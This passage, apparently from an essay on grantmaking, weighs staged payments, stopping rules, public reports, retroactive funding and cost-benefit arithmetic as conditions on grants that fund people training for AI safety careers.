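The main drawback is evaluation time, which Parikh thought such criteria could easily double. The LTFF's managers had just under three hours per application in 2022–23, so doubling it would have added about three hours per grant. Across the fund's roughly 250 grants a year, that comes to 750 hours, more than a quarter of what its 1.5 full-time staff could work. But the fund made only about 23 narrowly defined training grants a year, and criteria for those would have taken about 70 hours. The real figures would be somewhat higher, because managers presumably spent longer than average on the applications they approved. Even so, the extra time is only a weak reason not to set criteria for training grants, though it is a good reason not to set them for every grant.

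Staged payments are also harder on individuals than on organisations. A charity can often cover a late payment from its reserves, while someone studying full-time may need the money for rent.

### A date and a rule for stopping

A funder can also decide in advance when its support ends and what happens to any money left over. Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, written before the funder became Coefficient Giving, set default rules for people studying independently. Recipients who take a full-time job or otherwise stop early return money in proportion to the time left. Those who join a paid programme pause the grant, usually for up to six months in total, and finish it afterwards. Bailey had voluntarily followed much the same rule when he went to MATS.

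In the guidelines' example, someone receives $30,000 for six months of full-time self-study but takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two months. The recipient can either study for a seventh month at no extra cost to the funder or return $5,000.

Such rules add little work because recipients only have to report changes in their circumstances. But they don't affect someone who keeps studying and learns very little, and they make it expensive to leave honestly. Suppose someone with a six-month grant of $40,000 realises after two months that research doesn't suit them. If they reported this, they would owe $26,667 and have no income, whereas they would owe nothing if they kept quiet and read for another four months. The funder could ease this problem by letting people who leave keep an extra month's money as notice. In this example, it would still get $20,000 back.

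### Public plans and closing reports

The funding platform Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", people with expertise in AI safety who choose what to fund. Its *Where regrantors give* reports 331 grants totaling $5.1 million and includes regrantors' reasons for many of them. One grant, from September 2025, paid $32,000 for a three-month career change into AI safety research and software engineering.

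When a plan is public, outsiders can see what was not delivered. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* looks back at a grant for an overview of technical safety research. The overview came out in December 2024, but a polished report for policymakers, included in the more expensive version of the plan, did not. The spare money went towards the next year's edition. The shortfall was small and had a reasonable explanation, and donors could read about it within months.

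Publicity can help recipients too. Timaeus, a research organisation, began with $143,200 from Manifund's regrantors. One of its founders told Richardson that the public support had probably played a significant role in winning later grants.

But funders and recipients both prefer to publicise good news. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", and its main example is Timaeus. One success can be valuable enough to justify the cost of all the other grants, but it wouldn't tell a donor whether the career-change grants worked. The same post quotes a recipient's final report that calls the grant "absolutely clutch", a claim that readers can't check.

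A good report form helps, such as Wikimedia UK's *Template:Project grants/Report*, which requires grantees to restate the outcomes they expected, say whether they achieved them, and explain how they know. Some results would still be hard to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant for a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal failed, but a rival proposal that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. The blog's author wasn't sure whether to call the grant a success.

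### Payment after results

Funders sometimes pay for work that someone has already done. Manifund lists a $1,000 retroactive grant for presenting a poster at a workshop on AI governance. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support* describes a $39,000 grant, most of it for past work on how to communicate about AI safety. A funder who pays afterwards can judge a result instead of a promise, and doesn't have to negotiate criteria. However, a surprise payment can't have caused the work, so the policy is only useful if other people hear about it and expect similar payments.

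Learners without savings can't study for six months in the hope of being paid later. The payments would also have to be large. If 40% of learners find a placement, each successful one would need $100,000 to match a certain $40,000 on average, and most people would want more to take the risk. A funder could instead pay $30,000 at the start and $25,000 on placement, which costs the same on average. But a placement bonus rewards getting in somewhere, and Bailey thought he had already focused too much on that when he applied to MATS.

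### Places in supervised programmes

A funder can pay a programme to teach and supervise people instead of paying them to study alone. In June 2025, Manifund's regrantors gave $115,000 to Apart Research, which helps people from more than 26 countries do and publish safety research. That December, they gave $25,000 to PIBBSS. The funder can investigate one programme instead of many learners, and a mentor who meets someone every week can notice in the second week that they are stuck.

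Funding a training programme only helps if the programme adds places, since otherwise the money changes who gets trained but not how many. Full-time programmes are also difficult for people who can't move or leave their jobs. The funder still has to find out whether the programme works.

### A $40,000 grant, month by month

These conditions can work together. Suppose a software engineer gets $40,000 to spend February to July 2027 learning to build evaluations. The funder could set these terms:

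| Date | What the recipient does | Who judges it | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February | Agrees a one-page plan | Fund manager | $20,000 |
| 31 March | Submits a small evaluation of an existing AI model and a page on what it fails to measure, then discusses both for half an hour | A researcher who builds evaluations and had no part in approving the grant | $18,000 on 1 May |
| 30 April, only after a miss | Tries again | A different researcher | $18,000, or the grant ends |
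| 31 July, or on leaving | Sends a two-page closing report | Nobody grades it | $2,000 |

At the end of month two, the reviewer checks whether the evaluation runs and whether the recipient can explain why they built it that way. The explanation matters more than the code, because an AI agent could write most of the code in an afternoon. A job offer would be a poor condition at this stage. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells newcomers to expect learning and job hunting to take about a year.

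The recipient should be able to change the task as they learn more, for instance by agreeing a new one with the manager before the end of February. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's *Our Support* describes a similar approach, in which the foundation and the grantee agree on signs of progress and both expect those signs to change.

A recipient who fails the March review has until the end of April to try again, and the first payment already covers that month. If they fail twice, the grant ends and the funder saves $18,000, but the recipient keeps the first $20,000 and still gets $2,000 for a closing report. Anyone who decides in March that the work doesn't suit them can leave on the same terms without facing the review, so they have less reason to hide that decision.

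The manager might spend three hours agreeing the plan and the reviewer three hours on the check, both at $100 an hour. The recipient might spend five hours preparing, at $40 an hour. If a quarter of recipients need a second review at $300, the average cost is $875, or 2.2% of the grant. For comparison, evaluators receive 2% of the money funders allocate through them, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, which would be $800 on a grant of this size.

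The check's value depends mostly on how often it stops the wrong people. Suppose a funder makes 100 of these grants, half of which would succeed if completed, and the reviewers stop 15 of the 50 that would fail and 2 of the 50 that would succeed. The funder saves 17 × $18,000, or $306,000, and spends $87,500 on the checks. The remaining $218,500 pays for about 5.5 more grants. If half of those succeed, the funder gains 2.7 successful grants and loses 2. The gain disappears if the reviewers wrongly stop 3 grants instead of 2. If one of those would have been the rare large success that hits-based funders hope for, the check does far more harm than good.

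So the review should be easy enough that anyone who has studied seriously for two months passes, and only people who have barely started or are badly stuck fail. The calculation leaves out the value of expert feedback to someone working alone, which could easily matter more than the money saved.

### Who loses from these conditions

Grant recipients who expect a review may build something presentable when they would learn more from two months of mathematics. Lightcone Commons warns that there are few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that are hard for applicants to game. A conversation with an expert partly solves this, because it is harder to fake than a portfolio, and mentors in supervised programmes have such conversations regularly. Paying after results can also help if the funder waits long enough to see whether other researchers use the work. Requiring public reports probably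 makes the problem worse, because recipients then have to impress strangers.

Conditions can also discourage honest risk-taking. Bailey did well to change his plan halfway through, and BlueDot tells applicants that it expects their plans to change. A generous stopping rule protects learners best, because they can give up on a bad plan without losing next month's rent. Payment after results protects them least, because they bear the whole cost of failure.

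For uncertain work, it also helps to define success as getting an answer. Richardson counts Timaeus's first grant as a success if it showed whether a new approach to interpretability was worth pursuing, even if it produced no important research results. But the funder has to write this definition down at the start, like any other failure condition.

The $875 check is also too expensive for small grants. It would use up 5% of the median narrow training grant, and stopping that grant halfway would save less than $8,000. For a $5,000 grant, a one-page closing report is enough. A funder could enforce this easily with the rule in *Final Report* by Wave Farm, an arts organisation that refuses future funding to grantees who send their final reports late. The Esmée Fairbairn Foundation promises to ask only for information it needs and will use, which would be a sensible limit for grants of any size.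 In a supervised programme, the staff can handle most of the reporting, leaving little for the learner to do.

Public failure is a more serious problem for beginners than for established researchers, who have other work to point to. On Manifund, one person's request for money to train in AI safety is still online under their name, marked "Not funded" with a total of $0, where future employers can find it. Staged payments and stopping rules avoid this problem because a funder can keep them private. A funder can also publish the plan and the result without the name. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) lists up to $40,000 for an anonymous doctoral student's career in technical AI safety. Some readers in such a small field may guess who the student is, but a search for the person's name won't bring up the grant.

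### What funders are doing now

The Transformative AI Fund concentrates on getting new organisations started rather than on individual learners, because EA Funds thinks the field already has "a lot of machinery for finding and developing people". EA Funds expects much more money to arrive soon, citing an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropy. It thinks only organisations that can hire people and run projects could use that much money. It also thinks a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens.

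Learners who apply now compete with founders for a small budget. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for 25 grants of $40,000, and hoped to raise much more.

The fund has promised quarterly reports with an impact assessment, a breakdown of grants by cause and size, and explanations of a representative selection of grants. EA Funds also plans to include private grants in the totals, which would let it report how learners did without naming them. It asked people to judge the fund by these reports, not by the launch announcement. None seemed to be public in early December 2026, though the first wasn't overdue. Since the fund only opened in August, a first report could show what it funded but very little about results.

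Coefficient Giving still pays individuals to study, but its 2026 careers call was for organisations and projects that help other people change careers. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports 474 applications, of which 111 reached a detailed second stage. The funder had estimated only a 25% chance of getting more than 40. It had planned to spend about $5 million but awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organisations, and its other funds expected to support up to 16 more. Most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements. The call covered many causes, with global health the most common, so it is only indirect evidence of what the funder thinks about training in AI safety.

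Coefficient Giving estimates that these grants will return about 5,500 times their cost. This average is weighted by grant size and covers about 85% of the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains the method, mainly for global health. One unit of value is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. Staff estimate the probability of each step a project needs, multiply these to get the expected benefit, and divide by the cost.

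Their example is a $350,000 project to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, use it, and reduce the lead in paint as a result. The expected benefit was about 23,000 years of healthy life, or 2.3 billion units. That is around 6,500 units per dollar, compared with a minimum of about 2,000 for a grant.

Whether a $40,000 upskilling grant meets that minimum depends heavily on the value of a career. The grant would have to produce 80 million units, equivalent to 800 years of healthy life. If it raised the chance of a placement by 10 percentage points, each additional placement would need to be worth 8,000 years. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may find that plausible, and no amount of checking on the learner would show whether they are right. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists how to value different career changes as an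 open question, and asks whether the funder is being drawn too much towards what is easier to evaluate.

Coefficient Giving later checks some of its forecasts. After a 2025 call for organisations that raise money for effective charities, it compared the grantees' reported results with what it had expected. Ten grantees had moved about $14 million, and most had met or beaten the forecasts. After adjusting for quality and for donations that would have happened anyway, Coefficient Giving estimated a return of about five to one. It also says its careers grantees exceeded expectations in 2025, on measures including the number of career changes, but it gives no figures for them.

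The 2026 careers grants are too new for a similar check. Coefficient Giving found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, and is considering a project to set clearer standards. It has promised to share more as it learns how the grants turn out. One grant will pay to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in governments. But under Coefficient Giving's *RFP on Effective Careers*, most grants were to last one or two years and not be renewable by default, so the funder will have to check many of them without a request for more money to prompt it.
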